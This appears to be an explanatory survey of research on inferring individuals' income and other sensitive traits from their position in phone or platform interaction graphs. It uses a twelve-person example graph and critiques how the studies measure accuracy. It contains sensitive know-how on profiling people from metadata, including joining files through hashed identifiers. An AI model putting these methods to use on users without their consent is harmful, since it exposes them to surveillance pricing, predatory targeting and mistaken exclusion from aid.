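# Inferring income and other sensitive traits from a person's position in an interaction graph, and what it means for privacy on AI platforms

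## What an interaction graph is and what "position alone" means

Attribute inference means guessing a trait that a person hasn't disclosed, such as income, from other data. One such source of data is an interaction graph, which records who has contact with whom but not the content of those contacts. Phone companies hold interaction graphs because they bill for calls. Messaging services and social networks hold them too, and so can AI platforms, to the extent that people contact one another through them.

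In 2010, Eagle, Macy and Claxton compared calling patterns across British communities with an official index of deprivation. Communities whose members spread their calls over more varied contacts were better off, with a correlation of 0.73, according to *Poverty Mapping*, a review of the field by Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026). That result concerns whole communities, and inferring one person's income is a different and harder problem.

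People have good reasons to keep their economic status to themselves. A seller who knows a customer's economic status can charge as much as that customer will bear. The New York City Council voted 44 to 5 in November 2026 to bar businesses from using personal data in this way (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). Lenders can use economic status to decide which customers to pursue, and fraudsters can use it to decide whom to call. It can also determine who gets help. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Togo's emergency cash programme chose recipients partly with a model that estimated poverty from phone records, so a poor household could miss out on a payment if the estimate was wrong.

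### A graph of twelve people

A phone company might store a record of each call: the two numbers, the time, the length and the cell towers that carried it. Tan and colleagues list the same fields for real call records. We can take twelve customers and connect any two who spoke at least once last month.

```
Eva   Finn         Gita   Hugo
  \   /              \   /
   Ben ------------- Carla
      \             /
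        \         /
          \     /
            Ana
             |
            Dan
             |
            Iris
             |
            Jon
           /   \
        Kim     Leo
```

Each person is a node and each line is a tie. A person's degree is the number of direct contacts they have. Ben and Carla have degree 4, Ana and Jon 3, Dan and Iris 2, and the other six people 1. A person's ego network is that person plus their direct contacts, so Ana's consists of Ana, Ben, Carla and Dan. Analysts often include the contacts' own contacts too, which adds Eva, Finn, Gita, Hugo and Iris to Ana's network.

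The company's records contain only metadata, which is data about a communication, such as who took part, when, how often and for how long, not what anyone said. *Machine Learning Against Terrorism* makes this distinction for phone calls and email. It says advocates of mass surveillance rely on it because metadata sounds less invasive than content, and it considers this argument at least partly flawed. The drawing above contains even less information than the metadata because it omits times, lengths and places. Removing names too would not make the people in it anonymous. *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata*, which used crowdsourced data, found that re-identifying people in telephone metadata is trivial.

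In 2024, someone downloaded records of the calls and texts of nearly all AT&T's cellular customers, covering six months of 2022 (AT&T, 2024). These records form a real graph of almost this bare kind. They showed which numbers each number had been in touch with, and contained no content, names or time stamps, but AT&T acknowledged that anyone can often match a number to a name with public online tools.

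### Position alone

A person's position is everything one can compute about them from the ties alone, without using anyone's name or traits. With every name erased from the drawing, Ana's node still has three contacts, two of whom also talk to each other, and those contacts have four, four and two contacts of their own. Jon's node also has three contacts, but they have only two, one and one.

Two people can share a position even if they are far apart in the graph. Swapping the left and right sides of the upper half of the drawing would put Eva where Gita was and leave every tie intact, so graph theorists call the two automorphically equivalent. Eva and Finn meet a stricter standard, structural equivalence, because each has Ben as their only contact. *Towards Understanding and Evaluating Structural Node Embeddings* (2021) notes that structurally equivalent people are never more than two steps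 apart, and that exact matches of either sort are rare in real networks. In practice, analysts therefore look for similar positions, treating well-connected people as alike and go-betweens as alike.

To guess Ana's income from position alone, an analyst needs data on the ties around her and a rule that links position to income. In *Inferring Personal Economic Status from Social Network Location*, Luo, Morone and colleagues (2017) looked for such a rule among phone users in a Latin American country.

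The rule has to be learned by comparing positions with the actual incomes of at least some people, because having three contacts, two of them busy, doesn't in itself mean someone is rich. A known value, such as a bank's record of someone's income, is called a label. *Computational Socioeconomics* (Gao, Zhang and Zhou, 2019) describes the usual method, which is to survey a tiny fraction of households, train a model to predict their income from phone data, and then run the model on everyone. Even a position-only method therefore needs labels once, but after that it can guess the incomes of people whose contacts' incomes are all unknown.

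A model may have to be trained separately for each population. Tan and colleagues describe a test by Blumenstock with phone data from Rwanda and Afghanistan. His models accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in wealth when he trained and tested them in the same country, but 5 to 7 percent when he trained them in one country and tested them in the other. The models used many phone habits besides position, so the test doesn't show how well a model based on position alone would work in a new population. It is still a reason not to assume that such a model would work well there.

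### The labels of a person's contacts

If the names are restored and a bank reveals that Ana's contacts Ben and Carla earn a lot, but has no record of Ana, the natural guess is that she earns a lot too. This guess rests on homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves, and not on how many contacts Ana has or how busy they are. *A Bayesian Approach to Income Inference in a Communication Network* (Fixman, Berenstein and colleagues, 2018) reports a rank correlation of 0.474 between the incomes of callers and of the people they called, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect match.

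This method needs Ana's ties and the incomes of the people she is tied to. Ana can't control whether Ben's bank shares his data. But if Iris, Kim and Leo all bank elsewhere, the method can't infer Jon's income, however distinctive his position. Fixman and colleagues note that the approach works for any trait with strong homophily. *Unified framework for measuring segregation resolves how social and geographical space jointly shape connections* (2026) finds clear homophily by race and education as well.

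### Machine-learned coordinates

An embedding is a list of numbers that a learning algorithm gives each node so that closely connected nodes get similar lists. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) introduced a method that researchers still use. It takes random walks through the graph, each starting at one person and moving to a random contact, then to a random contact of that contact, and so on. One walk might run Ana, Ben, Eva, Ben, Carla. The algorithm treats the walks as sentences and the people as words, and it gives similar numbers to people who often appear in the same walks. Eva's numbers are therefore close to Ben's and far from Kim's, although Eva and Kim are both at the end of a line.

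The numbers work like coordinates on a map. A house's latitude and longitude are not enough to estimate its price without knowing what some nearby houses cost. In *Embeddings of Nation-Level Social Networks*, Pial, Hafner and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to income in the Netherlands, using a graph of roughly 17 million people linked in official registers by family, household, work, school and neighbourhood. They computed coordinates for everyone, trained a model on people with known incomes, and tested it on others whose incomes they had held back. The method therefore requires a large part of the graph and the known incomes of other people in it. Separate training runs produce different coordinate systems, so a model fitted to coordinates from one run cannot be applied directly to those from another.

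These coordinates differ from position, though the two are easy to confuse because both come from the ties without anyone's traits. Rossi, Jin and colleagues (2019) wrote *On Proximity and Structural Role-based Embeddings in Networks* to counter this confusion. In their account, an algorithm can learn a role (a word they use interchangeably with "position") on one network and recognise it on another, whereas membership of a tightly knit community has no meaning outside the network it came from. They class DeepWalk as a community-based method, and they expect community-based embeddings to do well where homophily is strong and role-based embeddings to do well where it is weak.

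The confusion persists. *Population-Scale Network Embeddings Expose Educational Divides* (2025) describes embeddings of the Dutch population as encoding each person's "position within the network", including structural roles. That description fits only some algorithms. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) names several, including struc2vec, that are designed to give similar numbers to people in similar roles even when they are far apart in the graph. The vocabulary adds to the confusion. *On the Equivalence between Positional Node Embeddings and Structural Graph Representations* (2019) uses "positional" for the embeddings and "structural" for the descriptions that must be identical for look-alikes such as Eva and Gita.

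### Measures of success

Most of the studies report R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a prediction accounts for. One can compute it over persons or over groups, and the two can differ enormously. Take nine people, and let a score sort them into three groups:

| Score | Incomes (thousand dollars) | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10, 30, 50 | 30 |
| Middle | 20, 40, 60 | 40 |
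| High | 30, 50, 70 | 50 |

If we predict each person's value using their group's average, the prediction is perfect across groups (R² = 1), because the averages rise linearly with the score. Across individuals, R² is only 0.2. The squared errors add up to 2,400, compared with 3,000 if we ignore the score and predict the overall average of 40 for everyone. Averaging hides the spread within each group, and that spread causes all the error in predicting individuals.

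Real data show the same gap. Tan and colleagues report that wealth predictions from Rwandan phone records correlated at 0.68 with the wealth of individuals and at 0.92 with averages from a national survey. Squaring these correlations gives about 0.46 and 0.85. Predictions of individuals' taxable gross income from the Dutch embeddings had an R² between 0.21 and 0.26.

For yes-or-no traits, such as being wealthy, researchers mostly use AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the trait gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a method ranks five people from most to least likely to be wealthy as Ben, Dan, Ana, Jon, Eva, and only Ben and Ana are wealthy. There are six pairs of a wealthy person and one who isn't, and the method orders all of them correctly except Ana and Dan. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83.

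*Comparison of Feature Extraction Methods and Predictors for Income Inference* (Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute, 2018) shows why it helps to separate the kinds of inference. It compares ways of telling high earners from low earners among people with at least one contact of known income. Counts of calls, minutes and texts, with nobody's income attached, gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58, while methods that used the contacts' incomes reached 0.67 to 0.75. The counts measure how much people use their phones more than how the graph is laid out around them, so their weak result is not a fair test of inference from position alone. But the comparison does show that a good score for "network data" may come mostly from other people's labels.

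The last figure to check is the base rate, the share of people who have the trait. If three of the twelve people in the drawing are wealthy, the base rate is 25 percent, and labeling everyone "not wealthy" is 75 percent accurate without using any information about them. The same accuracy would show much more in the comparison by Fixman, Minnoni and Sarraute, who split people into two income groups of equal size, because giving everyone the same label there would be right only half the time.

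### Who might make the guess

The operator runs the platform and holds the raw graph, which contains every tie the platform has recorded. It can compute any position in the graph but may not know what its customers earn.

A buyer or recipient of the data can fill that gap. Most of the team behind the Bayesian study worked at Grandata Labs, an analytics firm that combined a phone company's call records with income data from a bank. In both files, phone numbers were replaced with codes from the same hash function (a fixed scrambling procedure). Each customer therefore had the same code in both, so the researchers could join the files without the phone numbers.

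An outside observer sees only published data or network traffic, and so has to work with fragments of the graph. Theft can give an outsider a graph that normally only the operator sees. In September 2026, a US court sentenced Cameron Wagenius, a soldier, to 70 months in prison for hacking phone companies and stealing the call and text metadata of more than 100 million AT&T customers (Krebs, 2026, *U.S. Soldier Gets 70 Months in Prison for AT&T, Verizon Extortions*). Wagenius and his alleged partners got in through poorly secured accounts at a cloud storage service.

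## How position is measured and tied to wealth

In the graph of twelve people above, Ana and Jon each have three contacts, but Ana's contacts are much busier than Jon's. A count of contacts doesn't reflect this kind of difference, but network researchers have devised many scores that do. Luo and colleagues tested several of them against the credit limits of phone users, leaving out any that take too long to compute for a hundred million people.

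### The measures

Degree is the simplest measure and the one on which Ana and Jon tie.

A person's k-shell reflects how deep inside the network they are. To find it, we remove everyone who has only one contact, and repeat until nobody left has only one. The people removed so far form shell 1. We then do the same for people with two or fewer contacts, who form shell 2, and continue with higher numbers until the graph is empty. In our graph, Eva, Finn, Gita, Hugo, Kim and Leo are removed first. That leaves Jon with only Iris, so he is removed next, then Iris, then Dan. Ana, Ben and Carla are all connected to each other, so each still has two contacts and belongs to shell 2.

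Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, used k-shells to predict how far a disease or rumour would spread from a given person. In simulated outbreaks on real networks, including one of hospital patients in Sweden, the starting person's shell predicted the size of the outbreak better than their degree did. People with many contacts at the edge of the network, like Jon but on a larger scale, were poor spreaders.

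PageRank is a score Google developed to rank web pages. Everyone starts with a score of 1 and, in each round, divides their score equally among their contacts. In the version that Luo and colleagues used, a person's new score is 0.3 plus 0.7 times what they receive. If we treat every tie as running both ways, Jon gets all of Kim's score, all of Leo's and half of Iris's, so his new score is 0.3 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 2.05. Ana gets a quarter of Ben's, a quarter of Carla's and half of Dan's, so her new score is 1.0. Once the scores settle, Jon has 1.59 and Ana has 1.24. Contacts with many ties add little to a person's score because they divide their own among so many people.

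Collective influence (CI) works the other way round. It is high for a person with many contacts who also have many contacts:

CI(i) = (kᵢ − 1) × the sum of (kⱼ − 1) over every person j at distance ℓ from i

Here kᵢ is the degree of person i, and ℓ is how many steps away from i we look, so ℓ = 1 means direct contacts. At ℓ = 1, someone with three contacts of degree 6 has a CI of (3 − 1) × (5 + 5 + 5) = 30. If the three contacts had degree 2 instead, the CI would be (3 − 1) × (1 + 1 + 1) = 6. Subtracting one leaves out the tie along which a message would have arrived, so only onward ties count. It also gives anyone with a single contact a score of zero, however well connected that contact is. Ana's CI is 2 × (3 + 3 + 1) = 14 and Jon's is 2 × (1 + 0 + 0) = 2, so CI and PageRank rank them in opposite orders.

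*Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation* (Morone and Makse, 2015) introduced CI as a way to find the smallest set of people whose removal would break a network into disconnected pieces, not as a measure of wealth. The algorithm removes the person with the highest CI, lowers the degree of that person's contacts by one, recalculates, and repeats until no large piece is left. Some of the people it picks have few contacts themselves but are connected to hubs, people with very many contacts. On a network of Twitter users, removing the same number of people by degree, PageRank or k-shell left 30 to 70 percent of the network in one piece. This is good evidence that CI finds the people who hold a network together, but the theory behind CI doesn't establish whether those people are also rich.

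The diversity ratio needs slightly more data than the other measures because it counts calls and texts as well as ties. An algorithm first sorts the network into communities, which are groups whose members communicate with each other more than expected by chance. A person's diversity ratio is the number of communications they have with people outside their community divided by the number they have with people inside it. Suppose the algorithm puts Ana, Ben, Carla and the four people above them in one community and the other five people in another. If Ana had ten calls in total with Ben and Carla and five with Dan, her ratio is 0.5. Jon's ratio is zero because all his contacts are in his own community.

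### Rich and poor areas

The early evidence linking measures like these to prosperity was about places. *Network Diversity and Economic Development* (Eagle, Macy and Claxton, 2010) compared people's calling patterns with an official deprivation index for 32,482 UK communities. It used records from August 2005 covering more than 90 percent of the country's mobile phones and over 99 percent of its landlines, which formed a network of 65 million nodes and 368 million two-way ties. It located landlines by their telephone exchanges.

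Their main measure was how evenly a person spreads their calls:

D(i) = −Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ) / log(k)

where pᵢⱼ is the share of person i's calls that involve contact j, and k is the number of contacts. Someone who divides their calls equally among four contacts scores 1. Someone who has 70 percent of their calls with one contact and 10 percent with each of the other three scores 0.68.

This measure correlated with prosperity at 0.73. The number of contacts correlated less strongly, at 0.44, and call volume correlated negatively, at −0.33. People in Stoke-on-Trent, one of the least prosperous places in the country, made more calls than average but had some of the lowest diversity scores. People in prosperous Stratford-upon-Avon had very diverse networks without calling more than average.

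This diversity measure only captures how evenly people divide their phone time among their contacts, so a woman who spends equal time on the phone with each of her four sisters gets a perfect score. Eagle and colleagues also counted structural holes, which are missing ties between a person's contacts. The four sisters would presumably talk to each other and leave no holes. Structural holes had a correlation of 0.72 with prosperity, so the result doesn't depend on how evenly people spread their calls. A composite of the two measures reached 0.78. Bruggeman (2010) posted a comment on the study arguing that the benefits of diversity depend on context, but later withdrew it.

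Other datasets show similar patterns. Tan and colleagues describe research with phone data from Côte d'Ivoire and another developing region, in which areas with lower degree and less evenly spread communication tended to be poorer. *Network structure and economic prosperity in municipalities* (2018) found, in a Dutch social network with more than 10 million users, that municipalities with diverse networks were more prosperous and those with fragmented networks were less prosperous.

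None of this shows that richer people within an area have more diverse networks. Testing that requires financial data on individuals.

### Credit limits in Mexico

Luo and colleagues had such data, with records of calls and texts over 122 days. Their published paper refers only to a Latin American country, but an earlier draft, *Inferring Personal Financial Status from Social Network Location*, identifies it as Mexico and gives the dates as April to July 2013. After the team removed call centres and other lines that didn't look like personal phones, 107 million users and 246 million ties remained. The average user had fewer than five contacts.

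A bank supplied its clients' credit limits, and the team used scrambled phone numbers to match about 502,000 clients to the network. Limits ranged from $50 to $350,000. The team classed clients as wealthy if their limit was in the top quarter, above roughly $4,000.

The draft compares a richer and a poorer client who each had 30 contacts. The richer client's network, including contacts of contacts, held about 5,000 people, and the 30 contacts led into 25 communities. The poorer client's network held about 300 people, with links to 9 communities. Two people are weak evidence, but groups differed in the same direction. When the team took groups of about 2,700 clients and added everyone within two steps of them, groups drawn from the richest 5 percent grew to about 630 times their original size, and groups drawn from near the bottom grew to about 310 times.

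To compare the measures, the team sorted clients into groups with similar scores, calculated the share of wealthy people in each group, and fitted a trend to those shares. They did this for each measure, both alone and combined with age.

| Measure | R² alone | R² with age |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| k-shell | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| PageRank | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Collective influence | 0.80 | 0.93 |

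Every figure in this table is an R² over groups, so none of them measures accuracy for one person. The team couldn't fit an ordinary regression to individuals because the spread of credit limits changed as the score rose, which violates an assumption of the method, and because other influences on a single person's limit added a lot of noise.

The R² values also depend on how the team grouped clients. For k-shell, adding age lowers R² from 0.99 to 0.96. In an ordinary regression on the same data, adding a variable never lowers R², but here the two columns use different groups. The network had only about two dozen shells, so the 0.99 comes from fitting a line to about that many points, each an average over a large number of clients. CI takes a far wider range of values, and its 0.80 comes from as many as 200 groups. The comparison therefore doesn't show that k-shell is the better guide to wealth.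 Luo and colleagues preferred CI because shells are too coarse to separate a hundred million people.

PageRank is the clearest reason to be cautious about the right-hand column. On its own it has an R² of 0.28, and the trend is slightly negative, with fewer wealthy people at higher scores. Combined with age, its R² is 0.96. Older clients tend to have higher credit limits (the correlation is 0.42 across individuals), so age probably accounts for most of that fit. Without an R² for age alone, we can't tell how much any of the four measures adds to age.

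The logarithm of CI also has a 0.95 correlation with degree, so people with a high CI are mostly people with many contacts. The rest of the formula seems to help, since CI alone scores 0.80 and degree alone scores 0.51. Even so, the share of wealthy people rises and falls unevenly along both scales, and the team couldn't explain why.

The paper's most striking results depend on age as well as network position. When Luo and colleagues averaged each client's age rank and CI rank, the combined score had an R² of 0.99 over groups. A similar score built from age and the diversity ratio had an R² of 0.96. In the groups that scored highest on age and CI, about 70 percent of clients were wealthy, compared with 25 percent of all clients, since the top quarter counted as wealthy. Calling everyone in those groups wealthy would still be wrong for about three in ten. Luo and colleagues conclude in the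 introduction that CI "can accurately predict socioeconomic indicators at the personal level", which is more than group averages can support.

The basic association between CI and wealth looks solid. Clients with higher CI were more likely to be wealthy among both men and women, in richer and poorer postcodes, and at every age above 24. The association was stronger for people over 45 than for people under 30, possibly because younger clients have had less time for their finances to diverge.

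Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their data came from one country, and they make no causal claim. Their measure of wealth was indirect, since a credit limit might reflect how long a client has been with the bank as well as how much the client earns. The matched clients were about half a percent of the phone network, and all of them had credit. Even the bottom tenth had limits of up to 600 dollars, about a month's typical income at the time, so the study can't show whether CI separates people with modest means from people too poor to have a credit card.

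### The marketing trial

The team then used CI to sell credit cards. They built a new network of 72 million people from 91 days of calls and texts, and the bank's offer went out by text to about 657,000 of them. Another 48,000 people, chosen at random, served as a control group. The trial used CI without age, so it is a cleaner test of position than the earlier 0.99 and 70 percent results.

| Group | Response rate | Compared with control | Compared with all recipients |
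|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth by CI | 0.26% | 0.8 times | 0.4 times |
| Ninth tenth | 1.00% | 3.0 times | 1.6 times |
| Top tenth | 0.87% | 2.6 times | 1.4 times |
| All ten tenths | 0.63% | 1.9 times | 1 |
| Random control | 0.33% | 1 | 0.5 times |

The response rate rose at every step from the lowest tenth to the ninth, then dipped in the highest. With around 65,000 people in each tenth, such a steady rise is very unlikely to be due to chance, so position alone clearly helped predict who would respond.

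The size of the effect is less clear. Luo and colleagues report a threefold gain over random targeting, which is right for the second-highest tenth by CI but not quite for the top tenth. They also report a fivefold gain over people with the lowest CI, but in their table the top tenth responded at 3.4 times the rate of the lowest tenth, and the second-highest at 3.9 times.

The control group's response rate is also puzzling. According to the paper, the tenths come from ranking the whole network by CI. If so, a random sample of the network should respond at about the average rate of the ten, 0.63 percent, or about 300 responses from 48,000 people. The control group produced about 160. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the control group must have differed from the recipients in some way other than being chosen at random. Perhaps the recipients had unusually high CI overall. *Theories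 for influencer identification in complex networks* (2017), a review that retells the study, describes them as people selected for high CI, although a tenth of them scored 48 or less when scores ran as high as 2.7 million. Until someone explains the gap, the comparison with all recipients is safer, and it puts the gain at about 1.6 times at best.

The trial also measured interest in a credit card, not wealth, so it is an indirect test, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. People with a high CI have many phone contacts and may simply be more likely to read a text and act on it.

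### Why position might go with wealth

The best-known explanation comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1973 paper "The Strength of Weak Ties". Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same news, so word of a job or a business opportunity is more likely to come from an acquaintance in another circle. Ronald Burt made a related argument about structural holes, which are missing ties between a person's contacts. In his research on organisations, people with more of these gaps among their contacts earned more. In both accounts, a good position helps people become better off.

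Wealth can also improve a person's position in the network. Jahani, Fraiberger and colleagues (2023), in *Long ties, disruptive life events, and economic prosperity*, point out that wealthier people can afford to travel and dine out, which helps them make and keep contacts in different circles, and that some professions bring people into contact with many others. They think causation probably runs in both directions. In an earlier conference poster, *Social Network Influence and Personal Financial Status*, Luo and colleagues proposed that people reshape their contacts to maximise their social status, but in the published paper they say that the data can't support any causal conclusion.

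Luo and colleagues accept that homophily may also explain part of their result. If wealthy people have more contacts and mostly talk to each other, their contacts also have many contacts, so they all get a high CI.

CI might also partly reflect the cost of calls, since people with less money might phone fewer people. Luo and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because a typical monthly phone bill was about 17 dollars and a typical monthly income about 600. They also found no significant link between wealth and the number of calls and texts per contact. This only partly addresses the concern, because people short of money could call fewer people and still talk to the rest as often as before. The researchers say they can't rule out an effect of cost.

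Cost seems to be an incomplete explanation, given evidence from outside the phone network. In *Social Network Structure, Wealth, and Wealth Inequality Across Cultures*, Power, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 3,500 households in 46 mostly rural communities across 28 countries. They asked people whom they turned to for help such as loans and food, and recorded what each household owned. In almost all the communities, wealthier households gave help to more households. They also tended to receive help from more households, although that result was less consistent and depended on how the researchers adjusted for household size. Phone bills can't explain these patterns, but the ties are ones of support within small communities, averaging 60 households, and a richer household has more to give. The findings therefore don't establish that CI would work in every such community.

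The study by Jahani and colleagues comes closest to a second test on individuals. They built a network from public comments that US Facebook users exchanged between December 2020 and June 2021, and looked at long ties, which connect two people who have no contact in common. They argued that earlier work relied mostly on averages for whole areas, which needn't hold for individual residents, so they compared people who were similar in number of contacts, age, gender and activity on the site. People with a larger share of long ties lived in richer zip codes, used more devices and more expensive phones, and gave to fundraisers more often. This suggests that wealth is related to how someone's contacts are arranged, beyond how many there are. However, the study had no direct data on income and didn't test CI.

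It also found that long ties have causes other than wealth. People who were at a high school around the time it closed had, years later, about 6 percent more long ties than people who had attended the same school earlier. A disruption in adolescence can therefore give someone a network that resembles a wealthy person's.

The measures can also disagree about the same person. All three of Jon's ties are long because none of his contacts know each other, but only one of Ana's is, because Ben and Carla talk. An analyst using long ties would guess that Jon is richer, while one using CI would pick Ana.

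## How accurate the guess is for one person

Luo and colleagues measured success over groups of bank clients in Mexico, but a lender has to assess one applicant. Suppose a phone company scores 9,000 customers by their position and sorts them by score into ten groups of 900. The lowest group contains 135 wealthy people, and each group after it contains 20 more than the last, up to 315 in the highest. The share of wealthy people therefore rises from 15 percent in the lowest group to 35 percent in the highest, and is 25 percent overall.

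A line through those ten shares fits perfectly, so R² over groups is 1. To get R² over people, we count each wealthy customer as 1 and everyone else as 0, and predict the wealthy share of each customer's group. The squared errors add up to about 1,651, compared with about 1,688 if we predict 25 percent for everyone, so the score accounts for about 2 percent of the variation between people. Its AUC is about 0.60, counting a pair from the same group as half right.

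The score doesn't improve a yes-or-no guess about whether someone is wealthy. Even in the top group, 585 of the 900 people aren't wealthy, so "not wealthy" is still the best guess for every customer.

The trouble is that R² over groups depends on how straight the line is, not on how steep it is:

| Share of wealthy people, lowest to highest group | R² over groups | R² over persons | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
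| 24% to 26% | 1 | 0.0002 | 0.51 |
| 15% to 35% | 1 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| 0% to 50% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.74 |

Real predictions show a similar gap. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) trained a model on phone records and survey answers from Togo to predict how much people consume per day. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with consumption in individual households and 0.92 with average consumption by prefecture. The squared correlations are 0.21 and 0.85. The prefecture figures average predictions for about 5 million subscribers, so most individual errors cancel out.

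### A test with bank records

Fixman and colleagues' comparison of methods measures accuracy for individuals, using three months of calls and texts from a phone company and incomes from a bank. The groups of high and low earners are the same size, so random guessing would be right half the time.

The researchers described each person by the phone traffic in rings around them. In our graph of twelve people, Ana's first ring is her own traffic with Ben, Carla and Dan, with incoming and outgoing calls, minutes and texts counted separately. Her second ring is the traffic on the ties that lead outwards from those three, such as Ben's calls with Eva and Dan's with Iris. The third ring is the traffic one step further out. A second version of these features also recorded whether the person at the other end of a tie was a high or low earner, where the bank's data showed this.

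The team trained two standard models on each version: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They also tried two simpler methods that use only the incomes of a person's contacts: a majority vote and the Bayesian method from their earlier work.

| Method | Accuracy for people with a contact of known income | Accuracy over the whole graph |
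|---|---|---|
| Traffic in rings, no incomes | 53.5–58.2% | 53.4–58.3% |
| Traffic in rings, split by contacts' income group | 67.1–71.4% | 56.5–61.4% |
| Majority vote of contacts | 68.1% | 56.5% |
| Bayesian method | 69.3% | not reported |

Without using anyone else's income, the best model classified about eight more people in a hundred correctly than a coin toss would. Adding the second ring raised the random forest's accuracy from 54.8 to 58.2 percent, so knowing how busy a person's contacts are helps a little. Collective influence is based on the same intuition, but the study didn't test it or k-shell, which might do better or worse than traffic volumes.

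Knowing contacts' incomes raised the best accuracy by 13 percentage points among people who had at least one contact of known income. Over the whole graph it added only 3 points, because many people there had no such contact. The guesses might still be useful to a bank that wants to find some wealthy customers rather than all of them. When the majority vote labeled someone in the whole graph a high earner, it was right about 75 percent of the time, although it found only a fifth of the high earners.

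The AUCs quoted earlier from this study are probably somewhat too low for every method except the Bayesian one. For those other methods, the AUC is within 0.001 of the accuracy. With two groups of equal size, this happens if the AUC is calculated from the final yes-or-no answers instead of the scores behind them, which discards most of the ranking. The Bayesian method's AUC of 0.746 is well above its accuracy, so it was presumably calculated from the scores. Fixman and colleagues conclude from the AUCs that the Bayesian method is the best, but the random forest has higher accuracy.

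### Surveys in four countries

Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, ran the same analysis in four countries. With people's consent, they matched survey answers to phone records, computed about 2,000 features for each phone and tested their models on people left out of the training data. An asset index, which scores a household's wealth by what it owns, was among the outcomes they predicted best.

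| Country | People in the survey | Number | Correlation with asset index | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | Rural households in one province | 528 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Malawi | Residents of the five largest cities | 5,469 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Côte d'Ivoire | National sample | 773 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Togo | National sample | 4,345 | 0.59 | 0.35 |

Even with a correlation of 0.59, the typical error is about 80 percent as large as it would be if we guessed the average for everyone. With a correlation of 0.20, it is about 98 percent as large.

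Income was much harder to predict than assets, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. Consumption fell in between, at 0.09 to 0.54. Aiken and her co-authors conclude that phone data captures long-term poverty better than conditions that change quickly. Income may also have been hard to predict because it is hard to measure with a survey where many people farm or work informally. Researchers have inferred income from graphs more successfully when they measured it with official records, such as the Dutch tax data and the bank incomes above.

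Models using only call data did almost as well as models using everything the phone companies recorded. Their correlations with the asset index ranged from 0.11 to 0.52, compared with 0.14 to 0.59 for models that also used data such as mobile payments and internet use. But call data contains much more than ties between people. Features drawn from it typically include the timing, length and frequency of calls, as well as the number and diversity of contacts.

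Phone records also include locations, which an interaction graph leaves out. In the earlier work on Togo, Aiken and colleagues built a version of their model that used only the locations of people's calls. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with consumption, nearly as high as the full model's 0.46. Much of what a phone company can infer about wealth may therefore come from where its customers are, so accuracy figures for phone data are not a reliable guide to how accurate a guess from ties alone would be.

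Location helps partly because cities tend to be richer than the countryside. That difference may also be why the models did worse in more uniform populations. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlations were 0.44 to 0.60 for the national samples, but 0.33 to 0.51 among city residents and 0.32 to 0.37 among rural residents.

We can expect some loss of this kind even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose wealth has a variance of 100 nationally and the prediction errors have a variance of 64. R² is then 0.36, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6. If wealth in the cities has a variance of 80 and the error variance stays at 64, R² falls to 0.2 and the correlation to about 0.45.

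A study in Haiti, *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024), found an even sharper drop. It predicted an asset index for 1,129 people from their phone records, leaving out precise locations. The rank correlation was 0.37 overall, but only 0.06 within the poorest third, 0.11 within the middle third and 0.21 within the richest third. The model could roughly separate rich from poor but could hardly rank people within the poorest third.

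Someone trying to infer these traits doesn't need many labels to reach this accuracy. In the four-country study, accuracy rose quickly over the first 1,000 to 2,000 people in the training data and more slowly after that. It was still improving slightly in the largest samples, at around 4,500 people, so more labels would help, but a modest survey is enough to start guessing about millions of subscribers.

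### How the guess ages

Those labels go out of date. People get richer or poorer, and the ways rich and poor people use their phones also change.

Barriga-Cabanillas and colleagues tested this in Haiti by resurveying 505 people in 2021, more than two years after the original survey. The correlation between their old model's predictions and wealth was 0.44 in 2018 and 0.37 in 2021, and R² fell from 0.19 to 0.13. They suggest several reasons, including changes in people's relative wealth, different phone habits during the pandemic and a shift to apps such as WhatsApp. Messages sent through an app don't appear in the phone company's records of calls and texts, although the app's operator may be able to record who contacted whom.

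The results don't establish that the old model became less accurate because of its age, however. According to the paper's abstract, the old model was 15 to 30 percent less predictive than one trained on the second survey. But in the detailed results, the newly trained model did worse than the old one, with a correlation of 0.32. The 15 to 30 percent drop is roughly how much the old model's performance fell after 2018. Perhaps wealth had become harder to predict from phone calls, or the second survey measured it less well.

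In Togo, Aiken and colleagues compared fresh data with data that was roughly 18 months out of date. Using an old model, or an old model with old phone records, reduced accuracy by 4 to 6 percent and the share of selected people who were really poor by 10 to 14 percent. About a fifth of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey hadn't been on the network in 2019, so the old records gave no prediction for them.

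Many aid programmes estimate poverty without phone data, using a proxy means test, a formula based on facts such as the number of rooms and children in a home. In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) studied these tests using ten years of surveys from four African countries. Error rates averaged 42.4 percent at first and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. Out-of-date facts about households contributed about three times as much to this increase as an out-of-date formula. If phone models behave the same way, an old copy of a graph would reduce accuracy more than an old model would.

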